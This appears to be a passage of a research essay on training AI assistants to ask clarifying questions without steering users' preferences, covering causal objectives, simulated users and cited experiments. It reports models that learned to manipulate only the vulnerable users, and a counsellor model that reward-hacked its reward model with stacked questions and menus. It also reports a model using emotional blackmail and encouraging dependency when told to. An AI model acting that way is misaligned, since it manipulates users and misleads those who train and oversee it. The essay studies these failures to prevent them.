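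Whether this is a flaw depends on what the developer wants. Carey suggests a path-specific objective when the worry is that the system will manipulate people, because it leaves them free to develop new interests. An impact measure suits a developer who wants to prevent a change whatever its source. For example, if political content creators are drawing a recommender's users into extremism, the developer may want the system to actively resist.

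Carey also describes a penalty that is easier to measure. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to compare the overall distribution of preferences under the two policies, so nobody has to know what a particular user would otherwise have wanted. After the leading question, 100 percent of users want a city trip, compared with 60 percent under the other policy, which is a divergence of about 0.74 bits. But the penalty would be zero if a message turned 30 percent of all users from hiking to the city and another 30 percent from the city to hiking, because the overall distribution would stay the same.

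Another approach limits how far the assistant can depart from messages the developer already trusts. Carey mentions *quantilisation*, in which an agent picks at random from the better part of what a trusted policy would do, instead of always taking the best option. Suppose a trusted policy asks the leading question one time in a hundred, and the assistant picks from the best fifth of that policy's messages. The assistant will ask the leading question at most one time in twenty, however well it scores, and convert at most 2 percent of users instead of 40. But if the trusted policy rarely asks the best neutral question, the assistant will usually pass it up too.

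## Can the required counterfactuals be computed for real conversations?

To score the question about mud under the partial cut, a developer needs to know what this user would have wanted if the assistant had sent a city plan instead, and how the user would have answered the question about mud if they had wanted that. Everything else about the user has to stay the same, including their mood and what they did that morning. The developer can't observe either counterfactual in a real conversation, which contains only one first message and one reply to it.

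### What experiments can settle

Suppose a developer randomly sends some users the default message ā and others a candidate message a. In the five-node weekend diagram, the score under the partial cut is

$$S(a) = \sum_p P(p \mid do(\bar a))\ \mathbb{E}\big[u(p, \pi_2(R)) \mid do(a), do(p)\big] - c(a)$$

where do(·) marks a value that the experimenter sets. The first factor comes from users who got the default message, 60 percent of whom want a city trip. The second is how good the plan turns out to be when someone with preference p replies to message a. The two factors can come from different people, so nobody has to be observed twice.

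This works for the neutral question, but after the leading question nobody still wants a hike, so the data contain no example of someone who wants a hike answering it. The formula avoids this problem by letting the experimenter set the preference directly, which is impossible with a real person. It also assumes that no hidden factor affects both the preference and the reply. For example, people in a hurry might prefer a simple city trip and also answer carelessly.

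Even experiments that can set every variable in the diagram cannot determine some effects. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, call an effect *identifiable* if such experiments determine its value uniquely. In their example, the drug AZT can cause pneumonia, which doctors treat with antibiotics, and all three affect the patient's survival. A researcher wants to know how AZT would affect survival if patients took only the antibiotics they would have taken without AZT. This would require the same patient both to have pneumonia, so that it affects survival, and not to have it, so that doctors prescribe only the antibiotics they would have prescribed without AZT.

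Avin and colleagues call a variable like the pneumonia a *recanting witness*, because it changes its story from one path to another. A variable W is one if three directed paths exist:

- a path from the action to W that the objective keeps,
- a path from W to the outcome that the objective keeps, and
- a path from W to the outcome that the objective cuts.

Experiments can't identify the effect in general if there is a recanting witness, but they can if there isn't one and no hidden factor affects two variables at once.

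The five-node diagram has no recanting witness, because the partial cut removes only an arrow that starts at the first message. But the diagram omits the user's reading of the message, through which the message affects both what they want and what they write back. If we add a node for the reading, it becomes a recanting witness, because the partial cut has to keep the arrow from reading to reply and remove the arrow from reading to preference.

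### Two worlds that no experiment can tell apart

Avin and colleagues prove their result with two models that agree in every experiment but disagree about the effect. The same numbers work for a weekend. Suppose users haven't thought about their plans yet, and any message brings either the city or the outdoors to mind. Whatever comes to mind determines both what they want and what they say. There are three equally common types of user, and they might be like this:

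| User | World A, after the default | World A, after the question | World B, after the default | World B, after the question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | Outdoors | City | City | City |
| Ben | City | Outdoors | City | Outdoors |
| Cleo | City | Outdoors | Outdoors | Outdoors |

In both worlds, two thirds of users think of the city after the default message and one third do after the question. A developer could test a million people without learning which world they live in, because each person gets only one first message. (Sending the other message afterwards doesn't help, since the user has already read the first.)

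The partial cut compares the plan a user asks for after the question with the one they would have wanted after the default. In world A these never match, so the question scores 0 before subtracting the penalty for asking. In world B they match for Ana, whose city plan is worth 1, and for Cleo, whose hiking plan is worth 0.5, so the average is 0.5.

According to *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020), a recanting witness blocks identification even if the chance terms at different nodes are independent. Cutting further upstream would make the effect identifiable, but in the new diagram the first message has only one outgoing arrow, to the reading. The developer can keep that arrow, which gives the ordinary objective, or remove it, which gives the full cut. Experiments can identify either one, but not the objective in between that keeps questions useful.

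Longer conversations add more recanting witnesses, which are variables whose effects the objective partly counts and partly ignores. For example, a reply can affect both the assistant's next message, which the objective counts, and the user's later preferences, which it ignores. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that experiments can't generally identify their objective beyond a single time step.

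The problem has partial solutions. Avin and colleagues note that it disappears in some models, such as linear ones, where each effect is a fixed multiple of its cause. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that milder assumptions could sometimes give bounds. In the example above, asking the question scores at most 0.5 in any world that fits the data, while sending a city plan at once scores 0.67, so the developer knows not to ask. A developer could also record what each user wants before the first message and use that as a fixed baseline. The score would then not depend on how the user would have read a message they never got. But recording a preference usually requires asking about it, and people like Ana don't have one yet.

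### Recovering preferences from choices

Users' past choices are a less intrusive source of data. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) treats each pair of responses shown to a person as a treatment and the person's choice between them as the outcome. We see what someone chose from the pair they were shown, but not what they would have chosen from any other pair.

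The people who see one sort of response may also differ from those who see another. In Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's example, medical experts ask about niche topics, get answers full of jargon, and like them. A reward model trained on those ratings could score jargon highly for everyone. Assigning prompts at random would break the link between who users are and which responses they see, but in real conversations users write their own prompts. Some features of responses also nearly always occur together. Complete answers are rarely short, so users' choices reveal little about how much they value completeness and brevity separately.

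Even with ideal data, choices reveal only differences in value. Adding the same amount to the value of every response to a prompt leaves the predicted choices unchanged, even if that amount depends on who is choosing. A hiker who values a hiking plan at 0.5 and a city plan at 0 makes the same choices as one who values them at 1 and 0.5.

Under the ordinary objective, the leading question beats the neutral one by 0.20 with the first pair of values and ties with it with the second, so a developer can't infer from choices how strong the incentive to steer is. The partial cut needs less information because it doesn't require comparing being a hiker with being a city lover. No message can change the baseline preference, so any amount added for hikers raises every message's score equally. With either pair of values, asking neutrally beats acting at once by 0.15.

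None of this recovers what someone preferred before an assistant influenced them. A hiker who chooses a city plan after the question about mud leaves the same record as someone who always wanted a city plan.

### A training procedure

A simulated user avoids some of these obstacles because a developer can write down its preference and run the same conversation twice. The following procedure combines published parts but is not itself a published method. It most resembles the setup in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026), where the user simulator and the judge see a summary of the user's goal but the assistant sees only the conversation. The default message and the cuts come from Farquhar and colleagues.

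1. Give a simulated user a recorded preference, such as wanting a hike, and hide it from the assistant.
2. Send the simulated user the default message and record what it wants afterwards. This is the baseline preference. (A developer who freezes the baseline can skip this step.)
3. Let the assistant write a candidate first message. Give it to a fresh copy of the simulated user, along with the instruction that this user has the baseline preference, and generate a reply.
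4. Let the assistant write its plan from the conversation alone.
5. Have a judge score the plan against the baseline preference, and subtract the cost of asking.
6. Update the assistant to make the higher-scoring messages more likely.

The partial cut deletes one arrow in the diagram but needs two changes to the program, because the preference affects both the reply and the score. The first change, in step 3, lets the message affect what the simulated user says but not the simulated user's preference. The second, in step 5, makes the judge disregard the simulated user's final preference. If a developer makes only the second change, the procedure becomes the earlier version that scores the real conversation.

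Suppose the assistant asks a hiker the question about mud. In step 2, the hiker sees a city plan and still wants a hike. In step 3, the simulator answers the question as someone who wants a hike, and presumably says so. The assistant sends a hiking plan and scores 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.45, the same as for a neutral question. With an ordinary simulated user, who might have given in and asked for a city trip, the assistant would have scored 0.95.

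The extra computation is modest in a short conversation. Suh and colleagues train with GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same task, and all the attempts for one simulated user can share one baseline. With eight attempts, the procedure adds one default exchange to eight ordinary conversations. The procedure takes more computation if the developer renews the baseline at every turn and simulates each default through to the end. A five-turn conversation, the longest Suh and colleagues allow, would then need up to 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 15 extra turns.

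Step 1 needs a source of preferences. Suh and colleagues get theirs by having a language model summarise what the user wanted in a real conversation. This is sensible for their purpose, but if the real assistant had already talked the user out of hiking, the summary might list "city trip", and the new assistant would train on a baseline that the old one had shifted. Summarising only the user's first message would avoid this, but first messages often leave out most of what the user wants.

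The identification problem comes back in step 3. The simulator always produces an answer, so the score can always be computed. But two simulators could match every experiment on real people and still give different scores, as worlds A and B do. The procedure replaces a quantity nobody can measure with an assumption built into the simulator.

### Keeping the luck the same

Language models pick each word, or piece of a word, partly at random. If a developer runs a simulated user twice with different messages, the replies may differ because the change in message affected them or because the random draws differed.

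Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, separate the two by reusing the draws. At each step, the model gives every possible token t (a word or part of one) a probability D_t. The method adds a random number U_t from a bell-like distribution called the Gumbel distribution, and picks the token with the highest total:

$$T = \arg\max_t\ \{\log D_t + U_t\}$$

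This procedure samples each token with the probability the model assigns it. To find what the model would have written in another situation, the method recomputes the probabilities for that situation and reuses the same random numbers.

Suppose a simulated user says "city" with probability 0.6 and "hike" with probability 0.4, and the random numbers are 0.2 for "city" and 0.5 for "hike". Different messages then change the probabilities:

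| Probability of "city" | Total for "city" | Total for "hike" | Reply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 (original message) | −0.31 | −0.42 | City |
| 0.7 | −0.16 | −0.70 | City |
| 0.5 | −0.49 | −0.19 | Hike |

When the same random numbers are reused, a message that makes "city" more likely can't change this user's answer from "city" to "hike". With fresh random numbers, 30 percent of the users who had said "city" would say "hike" after that message, and a developer might wrongly conclude that the message had changed their minds.

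The method also preserves some of the structure of longer text. In an illustration by Chatzi and colleagues, a model generates the statement that its favourite colour is blue, the colour of the sea. If they change "blue" to "purple" and generate the rest with new random numbers, the continuation contains a thank-you and a question about the user's favourite colour. If they reuse the original random numbers, the continuation describes purple as the colour of lavender. Reusing the numbers takes almost no extra computation, because the program only has to store the state of its random number generator at each step.

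But the Gumbel rule is an assumption. Other sampling methods can give each token the same probability as the Gumbel rule does but different answers about what would have happened, and we can't tell from the model's output which is right. Many systems also sample only from the most likely tokens, and Chatzi and colleagues warn that the guarantee in the table can then fail.

Another limit is that the method works on words rather than meanings. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that the method always raises the probability of the token the model actually produced. Suppose an undecided simulated user says "yes" to "would you like a city trip?" If the assistant had asked about a hike instead, the same random numbers would favour "yes" again, which would now mean the opposite.

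*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) takes existing text, infers random numbers that could have led a language model to produce it, and uses them to regenerate the text after a change to the model. A developer could try this on a real user's reply by treating it as a language model's output. But the inferred numbers would describe the randomness in that model's sampling and wouldn't capture influences on the real user, such as their mood that morning.

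### Keeping the user the same

The simulated user can become a different person with each assistant even when the random numbers are fixed. A short description such as "a 30-year-old man" fits many people, and the model fills in the rest from the conversation. *The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two health-coaching assistants talking to this man. If one discusses exercise in technical terms, the model may play a serious athlete with that assistant and someone less active with the other. If the less active man is more satisfied, his assistant may be better, or he may just be easier to please.

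Lin and colleagues call this *user drift*. It occurs because language models learn from records in which different people end up in different conversations, so they treat the assistant's message as a clue about the user's past. In the weekend example, a model that reads the question about mud may play someone who never liked hiking much, when the developer wanted a keen hiker who had just read a discouraging question. Including the user's recorded preference in the instructions prevents the crudest version of this, but the strength of that preference can still drift.

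They test for drift by asking about something the message couldn't have changed, such as the user's race. For the hiker, that could be whether they already own boots. If 40 percent of simulated users own boots after the neutral question and 15 percent do after the question about mud, the two conditions are simulating different people. To reduce the drift, Lin and colleagues collect answers to extra questions from both conditions, pick one answer at random for each user, add it to that user's description and run the experiment again. Adding details relevant to the experiment reduced the bias substantially, but adding less relevant ones helped inconsistently and sometimes made it worse.

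### Do simulated users change their minds as people do?

A simulator can sound like a person and still react differently than a person would to what an assistant says. In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, Huang (2026) took 1,777 real conversations in which an assistant had clearly challenged or endorsed a user's belief. Huang then had a language model write the user's next message. Real users pushed back after 20.5 percent of challenges and 8.2 percent of endorsements. A simulator based on OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna pushed back 27.1 percent of the time in both cases.

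The simulator seemed to react to whether the assistant was right. It pushed back on 21 percent of the assistant's challenges that a judge model rated correct and 49 percent of those rated incorrect. For real users, the figures were 19 and 24 percent. The simulator sometimes disagreed when the assistant endorsed the view the simulator was supposed to hold. A simulated hiker who is meant to think the museum is closed might therefore point out that it's open, and the assistant would never have to learn to say so.

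Showing the simulator examples of real replies brought its overall rate of pushback closer to people's, but it still didn't distinguish challenges from endorsements. Simulators based on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 did distinguish them about as much as people did, although they pushed back far too often, after up to half of all challenges. (Nobody assigned the challenges at random, so some of the difference among real users may reflect which conversations contained them.)

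Predicting who gets persuaded is harder still. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) used a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and publicly mark any reply that changes their mind. The study matched 3,016 successful replies with unsuccessful replies to the same posts, and asked eight language models to play the original poster. The models were wrong 41 to 46 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

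The paper reports that GLM-4.7 missed about 62 percent of the replies that had changed someone's mind, while Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite wrongly judged about 75 percent of those that hadn't to be persuasive. A developer who used GLM-4.7 to test an assistant for steering would therefore miss most of it, and one who used Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite would get many false alarms. The models also favoured replies that stayed close to the original post, whereas people were more open to replies that brought in new material.

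Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled comparison in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*. They asked 391 people in the UK for their views on three topics before and after reading Reddit comments, then had six language models simulate each person. The simulated people changed their views more often than the real people did, but by smaller amounts, and their views clustered around neutral positions.

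Given each person's real initial opinion, five of the six models showed no overall bias in either direction, though their individual predictions were still off by an average of 0.64 to 0.82 points on a five-point scale. Without that opinion, all six failed, and adding demographic and personality details didn't reliably help. This supports giving simulated users a recorded preference in step 1, but Pohl and colleagues warn that a simulation can drift away from realistic opinions over several rounds, even if it starts from real ones.

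A simulator can predict average preferences well while predicting individual ones poorly. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people from 52 countries compared four assistants, and GPT-4o simulated each person in a parallel experiment. The simulation roughly recovered which assistants people preferred overall, but it predicted individual judgments much less well than people's own earlier or repeated judgments would. Such a simulator might help a developer choose between two assistants, but the partial cut requires the baseline preference of one particular user.

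### What an unchangeable user hides

Many simulated users can't change their minds. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) finds that the simulated user in τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents, can't decline the goal it was given. It ends the conversation only when it has achieved that goal.

In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained simulated patients, students and chat partners with a reward for staying consistent with their descriptions, which reduced inconsistency by more than 55 percent. This is useful because a simulated patient with depression may otherwise become cheerful after a single exchange. But a reward for matching the original description also discourages a simulated student from changing their mind for a good reason.

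For training an assistant to ask, an unchangeable preference is convenient. It carries out the partial cut without any extra computation.

The same simulator can't show whether the assistant steers its user. The leading question changes no simulated user's mind, so it looks as harmless as the neutral one. If it also takes less of the user's time, training will favour it, and more simulated conversations wouldn't reveal the harm to real users.

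Testing for steering therefore needs a simulated user whose preference can change about as much as a person's would. Ordinary prompting may not produce one. In *DIAL*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2025) found that untrained simulators in mental-health conversations left out the negative and resistant behaviour of real users. They made a simulator more realistic by fine-tuning it on real sessions, then repeatedly training it against a second model that classified conversations as real or simulated.

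Another approach is to store the simulated user's beliefs separately from its words. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, asked people how much they agreed with a claim after every message from an AI persuader. About half barely changed their views, and the rest changed a lot early on, then drifted partway back. The researchers then built a simulated user around a small network of linked beliefs. At each turn, a language model splits the persuader's message into separate arguments, a fixed rule updates the beliefs, and a language model writes a reply that fits them. A judge model rated the simulated user's conversations 81 out of 100 for human-likeness, compared with 80 for real people and about 64 for ordinary simulated users.

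This design keeps the preference and the reply as separate steps in the program, much as the weekend diagram does. A developer could skip the update during training, so that messages affect only what the user says, and switch it back on to test for steering. Moore and colleagues built it for debates on 27 fixed claims, with a few supporting beliefs for each. A weekend plan would need its own network, and developers would have to measure how real people's preferences respond to ordinary questions before they could trust the update rule.

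## What happens when language models are trained to ask questions?

Developers have long unintentionally trained assistants with something close to a full cut. In the usual form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model trained on people's preferences scores each reply separately, and nothing the user writes afterwards changes the score. A message therefore earns no credit for drawing information out of the user, or for changing the user's mind in a way that makes a later plan more welcome.

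In the weekend example, sending a city plan immediately scores 0.60 on average. Asking either question scores −0.05, because it takes the user's time without delivering a plan, and the plan that follows counts only towards the second message. The assistant therefore sends the plan without asking, as it does under the full cut.

This cut is crude because it depends on timing, not on causal paths. If the user scores the reply right after reading it, a single message can still change what the user wants and immediately get a higher score for it. A city plan that opens with a paragraph about mud on the trails might do that.

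*COLLABLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) compared several rewards on two replies to a user who wants help with a function that splits a text file into words. One reply is code that puts everything in lower case and removes common words, without checking that the user wants this. The other is a question about what the user wants. A language model judging helpfulness rated the code higher. Both replies scored zero on a test of the finished program, because the code was wrong and the question contained no code. Adding terms for efficiency and engagement shifted the score slightly in favour of the question, but the question scored clearly higher only when the reward also covered the next two or three turns.

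### Scoring a message by what follows

Wu and colleagues' training method, CollabLLM, builds those later turns into the reward. For each candidate message, a language model plays the user and the conversation continues for up to two more turns. The system does this three times, scores each complete conversation and averages the results:

$$\mathrm{MR}(m_j \mid t^h_j, g) = \mathbb{E}_{t^f_j}\big[R^*(t_{1:j} \cup t^f_j \mid g)\big]$$

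Here m_j is the message, t^h_j is the conversation before it, t_{1:j} is the conversation including it, t^f_j is a simulated continuation, and g is the user's goal. The score R* is a measure of success at the task, minus a penalty for length, plus a language model's rating of how engaging the assistant was.

Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on three kinds of task, in which a simulated user wanted a working program, the solution to a hard mathematics problem, or a document resembling a particular article. The table compares one of the four trained versions with the base model, which was only told to ask questions.

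| Measure | Told to ask | Trained on later turns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Similarity to the target document | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Programs that pass their tests | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Correct mathematics answers | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| Interactivity on documents, out of 100 | 62 | 92 |

Interactivity rose much more than task performance did. On a question-answering benchmark it hadn't trained on, the trained model asked for clarification on 53 percent of ambiguous questions, compared with 16 percent for the base model. But it had also learned to ask when it didn't need to, and answered clear questions directly only 72 percent of the time, down from 90 percent.

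In one study, 201 people each wrote a blog post, story or personal statement with CollabLLM, a base model, or a model told to ask questions. Satisfaction was 17.6 percent higher with CollabLLM than with the base model, and participants finished 10.4 percent sooner. CollabLLM users also finished 15.6 percent sooner than those with the model told to ask questions, which tended to ask unnecessary ones. One participant complained that the base model "just agreed with me on pretty much everything".

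Wu and colleagues describe their reward as an estimate of a message's causal effect, because the simulation changes the message and lets the rest of the conversation follow. But this is the total effect, so it includes any reward the message gains by changing the user. Steering the user doesn't raise the assistant's score on their tasks, because the simulated user has a fixed target document and the system compares the result with it whatever happens in the conversation. The engagement rating has no fixed target. The judge is meant to rate the assistant but also reads the user's turns, so an enthusiastic reply from the user might raise the rating.

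The human participants had no target document. One praised CollabLLM for "making you think of things you never thought of". Both a good editor and someone who talks a writer into a different essay do this, and either could raise the writer's satisfaction.

### When is a question worth asking?

An assistant that earns credit for later turns still has to learn which questions are worth the user's time. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, put a price on them. Their assistant can answer directly, list answers to several interpretations, or ask. Someone who wants to know how many national basketball championships Louisville has won, for example, could mean the men's team or the women's. The reward is

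$$R = \mathrm{acc} - \alpha\, n_{\mathrm{clar}} - \beta\, |o|$$

where acc is the accuracy of the final answer from 0 to 100, n_clar is the number of clarifying questions and |o| is the length of the assistant's answer in words. The prompt tells the assistant the two prices, α and β. If a question would raise expected accuracy by more than α, it is better to ask than to answer directly, which is the same comparison as 0.20 against 0.05 in the weekend example.

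Training an assistant on the best conversation for each user would teach it to guess, because the best conversation for any single user is a lucky guess with no question. In the weekend example, a city plan for a city lover is worth 1 if given at once and 0.95 after a question, and a hiking plan for a hiker is worth 0.5 at once and 0.45 after a question. Berant and colleagues avoid this problem by first finding the sequence of moves that does best on average across all interpretations of a user's question, then training only on conversations that follow that sequence.

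On a benchmark that mixes ambiguous and clear questions, the trained model, based on Google's Gemma 2 9B, asked for clarification about 55 percent of the time when there was no penalty for asking, 43 percent when the penalty was 2 points and 18 percent when it was 20. It also adjusted sensibly to penalties it hadn't seen in training. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a stronger model that only had the penalties in its prompt, asked more often as the penalty rose. On ambiguous questions about financial documents, the trained model earned a reward of 54, compared with 45 for always asking and 42 for never asking. Choosing the best sequence of moves in hindsight would have earned 65.

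The assistant must also choose what to ask. M R and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to do this for image generation. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, hid up to 15 details, and rewarded the model for the share of hidden details that appeared in its final description. When the model could ask one question per hidden detail, training raised this share from 27.7 to 78.2 percent. When they couldn't ask anything, the trained and untrained models recovered about the same share, 13.6 and 14.8 percent, so the improvement came from asking and not from better guessing.

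The model was less good at knowing when to stop. When it could choose how many questions to ask, it usually asked too few and recovered 7 to 13 points less. Training with simulated users who might lose patience was supposed to teach it to ask the most valuable questions first, but the resulting model did no better with impatient users than the model trained with patient ones.

The effects of training carried over to human users. In 456 rounds with 76 participants, each person tried to get the assistant to reproduce a photograph and could stop answering questions at any time. With the trained assistant, they answered an average of 2.8 questions per round instead of 4.9, finished about a minute and a half sooner, and got images closer to the target. But both the questions and the answers were longer, so people read and wrote more words in total.

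The participants could look at the photograph throughout, and no question could change it. M R and colleagues note that people who delegate a task often have uncertain or changing preferences. Their results show that a model can learn to ask people useful questions, but not whether the same training would teach it to steer people who haven't made up their minds.

### Learning to ask too little

An objective can reward asking and still produce an assistant that rarely asks. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, Murphy and Saenz (2026) built three simulated medical tasks small enough to compute the best possible sequence of questions. The agent, based on a 4-billion-parameter medical model, starts with an incomplete case. It can ask whether the patient has a particular finding, with a penalty of 0.03 per question, and must eventually choose an action. Each action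 has a known value for each hidden condition.

In the diagnostic task, the best policy asks about 3.9 questions per case. The untrained model asked 2.5. After training on the final result minus a penalty for asking questions, it asked only 1.8, although its average score rose from 0.251 to 0.285. In one high-risk case of abdominal pain, the best policy checks four findings and then starts emergency treatment, which scores 0.83. The trained model's most common response was to ask one question and admit the patient, which scores 0.17.

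The best policy under this objective asks more than twice as many questions, so the incentive isn't at fault. That policy is hard to learn because the agent gets a single score at the end, which doesn't show which of its questions helped. Asking one fewer question avoids a 0.03 penalty every time, while a fourth question may help only in rare cases and only if the agent uses the answer well. An assistant trained with the partial cut could have the same problem. Its objective would favor the neutral question by 0.15, but the assistant might not learn to ask it.

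Murphy and Saenz tried adding credit for each answer that reduced uncertainty about the patient's condition:

$$R_{\mathrm{train}} = U - c\, n_{\mathrm{asks}} + \lambda \sum_t \Phi_t$$

U is the value of the chosen action, c is the cost of a question, and Φ_t is the drop in uncertainty after answer t. In the diagnostic task this raised the average score to 0.313, without the bonus, and the number of questions to 2.1, still far below the best policy. It helped most in moderate-risk cases. The share of them in which at least one of twelve attempts came close to the best possible score rose from 38 to 67 percent. (The test set contained only two high-risk cases, so it can't settle whether the bonus makes emergencies safer.)

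The size of the bonus affects how many questions the agent asks. In a task about the dose of a blood thinner, the best policy asks about 2.8 questions. The trained agent asked 1.2 with λ at 0.03, 2.7 with λ at 0.1 and 4.1 with λ at 0.2. A useful answer reduces uncertainty by about 0.33 units, so at λ = 0.1 the bonus of 0.033 just offsets the penalty for asking. But the average score at λ = 0.1 was slightly lower than with no bonus, because asking can improve decisions only a little in this task.

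A bonus for reducing uncertainty is safer here than it was for Wan and colleagues' teacher. The simulator fixes the patient's condition before the first question, so the agent can reduce its uncertainty only by learning about that condition.

Training can also undo careful questioning. In a task about renewing prescriptions, Murphy and Saenz trained a model on examples of careful questioning, and it then asked 2.8 questions per case. Reinforcement learning on the final result cut this to 1.3. The average score rose from 0.318 to 0.431, even though the average for the seven high-risk cases fell from 0.195 to 0.032.

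### Failing to use the answer

A question is also less useful if the assistant can't use the reply. *Clarification Is Not Enough* trained two small models on example conversations about financial reports, some of which contained ambiguous questions. Before training, the models almost never asked for clarification. Afterwards, they correctly chose to ask on 68 and 71 percent of ambiguous turns. But when they made the right choice, their final answers were correct only 28 and 18 percent of the time.

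Part of this gap came from the model asking the wrong question. When its question didn't match the one the benchmark expected, the simulated user called it irrelevant and the model learned nothing. Adding written-out reasoning to the training examples didn't solve the problem and sometimes made the results worse.

In the weekend example, suppose the assistant uses the reply correctly with probability r and otherwise sends the city plan it would have sent anyway. The neutral question then scores 0.55 + 0.20r, so it beats acting at once only if r is above 0.25. An assistant below this level is right to stop asking, and training it to ask more would only waste users' time until it gets better at using the answers.

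But if a leading question turns every hiker into a city lover, the assistant can ignore the reply, send a city plan and score 0.95 under the ordinary objective. A model that uses replies poorly therefore has more to gain from steering than one that uses them well. At r = 0.25, steering scores 0.35 higher than the neutral question, instead of 0.20.

### Steering only the users who can be steered

Rewarding an assistant based on how the user feels about a whole conversation reinforces both good questions and manipulation. Williams and colleagues showed in 2024 that when only 2 percent of simulated users were vulnerable to manipulative tactics, their models learned to recognise and manipulate those users while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

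The weekend example shows why this is hard to detect. If the leading question works on only 2 percent of hikers, using it on them adds 0.4 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.004 to the average score, which a developer would hardly notice. But the assistant gains 0.5 for each of those hikers, and a model that can identify them gets this gain without irritating anyone else. Random testing can also miss vulnerable users. If they make up 2 percent of all users, a random sample of 100 has a 13 percent chance of including none.

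That experiment used simulated users. The later studies by Sharma and colleagues and by Costello and colleagues didn't train a model on real people's ratings, but the ratings they examined suggest that real feedback can contain the signal that Williams and colleagues' models exploited.

### Questions that only look good

A developer could have experts judge the replies instead of users. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) did this for a model that acts as a counsellor. They trained a reward model on clinical psychologists' comparisons of replies, then trained the counsellor to score higher on that reward model. They also tested the counsellor on MindEval, a separate benchmark in which a judge model rates simulated counselling sessions from 1 to 6.

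The reward model's score kept rising, but the benchmark score peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.37. The counsellor had learned habits that the reward model scored highly, and several of them involved questions. It asked several questions at once, offered choices such as "either we could do this, or if you'd rather, that", and put simple questions inside long hypotheticals. About 60 percent of its replies also began with "Okay".

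In one example, a man says that meeting his wife after her dentist's appointment and having ice cream made him smile today. The counsellor asks what she was like "on that first date", then offers to talk about his family or something else instead. A version trained with penalties for such habits asks whether it was a special place or a spontaneous outing.

Judging replies separately may therefore not eliminate questions. It removes the reward for getting an answer, but a reward model may still score a reply higher just for containing a question, and training then produces questions whether or not the answers would be useful. In the weekend diagram, this effect is an arrow directly from the first message to the score. Neither the full cut nor the partial cut affects it, because it doesn't pass through the user.

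The habits could still influence users. An either/or menu determines which options a person considers, and Banchio and colleagues' model shows that much can depend on which options those are. Baldo and colleagues measured the quality of the counselling, but not whether the menus changed what patients chose.

They tried two obvious remedies. In the first, the counsellor trained on conversations containing up to four of its own replies, with a simulated patient writing in between, so that any repetition would appear in the text the reward model scored. The benchmark score still rose and then fell, and the stacked questions and menus came back. In the second, they added about 15,000 comparisons that marked the bad habits as worse and retrained the reward model. The counsellor then developed mostly different habits that exploited the new reward model.

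Their own method has a language model look for such habits every few steps during training and write a penalty for each. A judge then applies the penalties to every reply. The benchmark score ended at 3.80 with this method. But the method can only penalise a habit after it has appeared in several conversations, so it would probably be slow to catch a tactic the model uses on 2 percent of users.

### Goals that arrive after training

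An assistant's instructions can also give it a motive to steer the user, for example if the company deploying it tells it to sell a product or keep people talking. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan et al., 2026) tested 13 language models on 1,000 scenarios in areas such as consumer advice, emotional support and life planning. GPT-4o played the user for four turns. A judge model rated the assistant from 0 to 10 on each of 15 manipulative strategies and estimated how well the simulated user kept their independent judgment.

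For two models, the researchers then changed the assistant's goal. In one version, they told it to give complete, objective information and respect the user's autonomy. In the other, they told it to pursue an outcome, such as steering the user towards an option, prolonging the conversation or making the user more dependent.

DeepSeek-V3.2 reacted strongly to both instructions. When it was told to pursue an outcome, its scores rose by 0.70 for encouraging dependency and 0.36 for emotional blackmail, and simulated users resisted less. When it was told to respect autonomy, those scores fell by 1.41 and 1.03, and users resisted more. Fabrication became less common under both instructions, so the extra pressure to reach a goal came through emotion rather than invented facts, and a fact-checker would not have caught it.

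GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from earlier in 2026, had almost no change in its effect on users under either instruction. Yue and colleagues attribute this to stronger alignment training. If they are right, training can make a model less willing to adopt a manipulative goal that someone gives it later. (The usual doubts about simulated users apply, and here a language model also judged the manipulation.)

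A path-specific training objective wouldn't provide this protection by itself. It removes the reward for steering during training, but it doesn't train the model to refuse when an operator asks it to steer. The developer would have to include such requests in training and keep scoring those conversations by the user's baseline preference.

### Rewarding foresight instead of results

The methods so far either ignore what happens after a message or reward the message for it. *MONA* (2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", proposes a third way. Each action earns its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects:

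$$r = r^I + r^A$$

Here r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is the overseer's approval. Training optimises each step only for their sum, so later outcomes never affect the reward for an earlier step. The agent can still plan ahead, but only in ways whose benefits the overseer can foresee.

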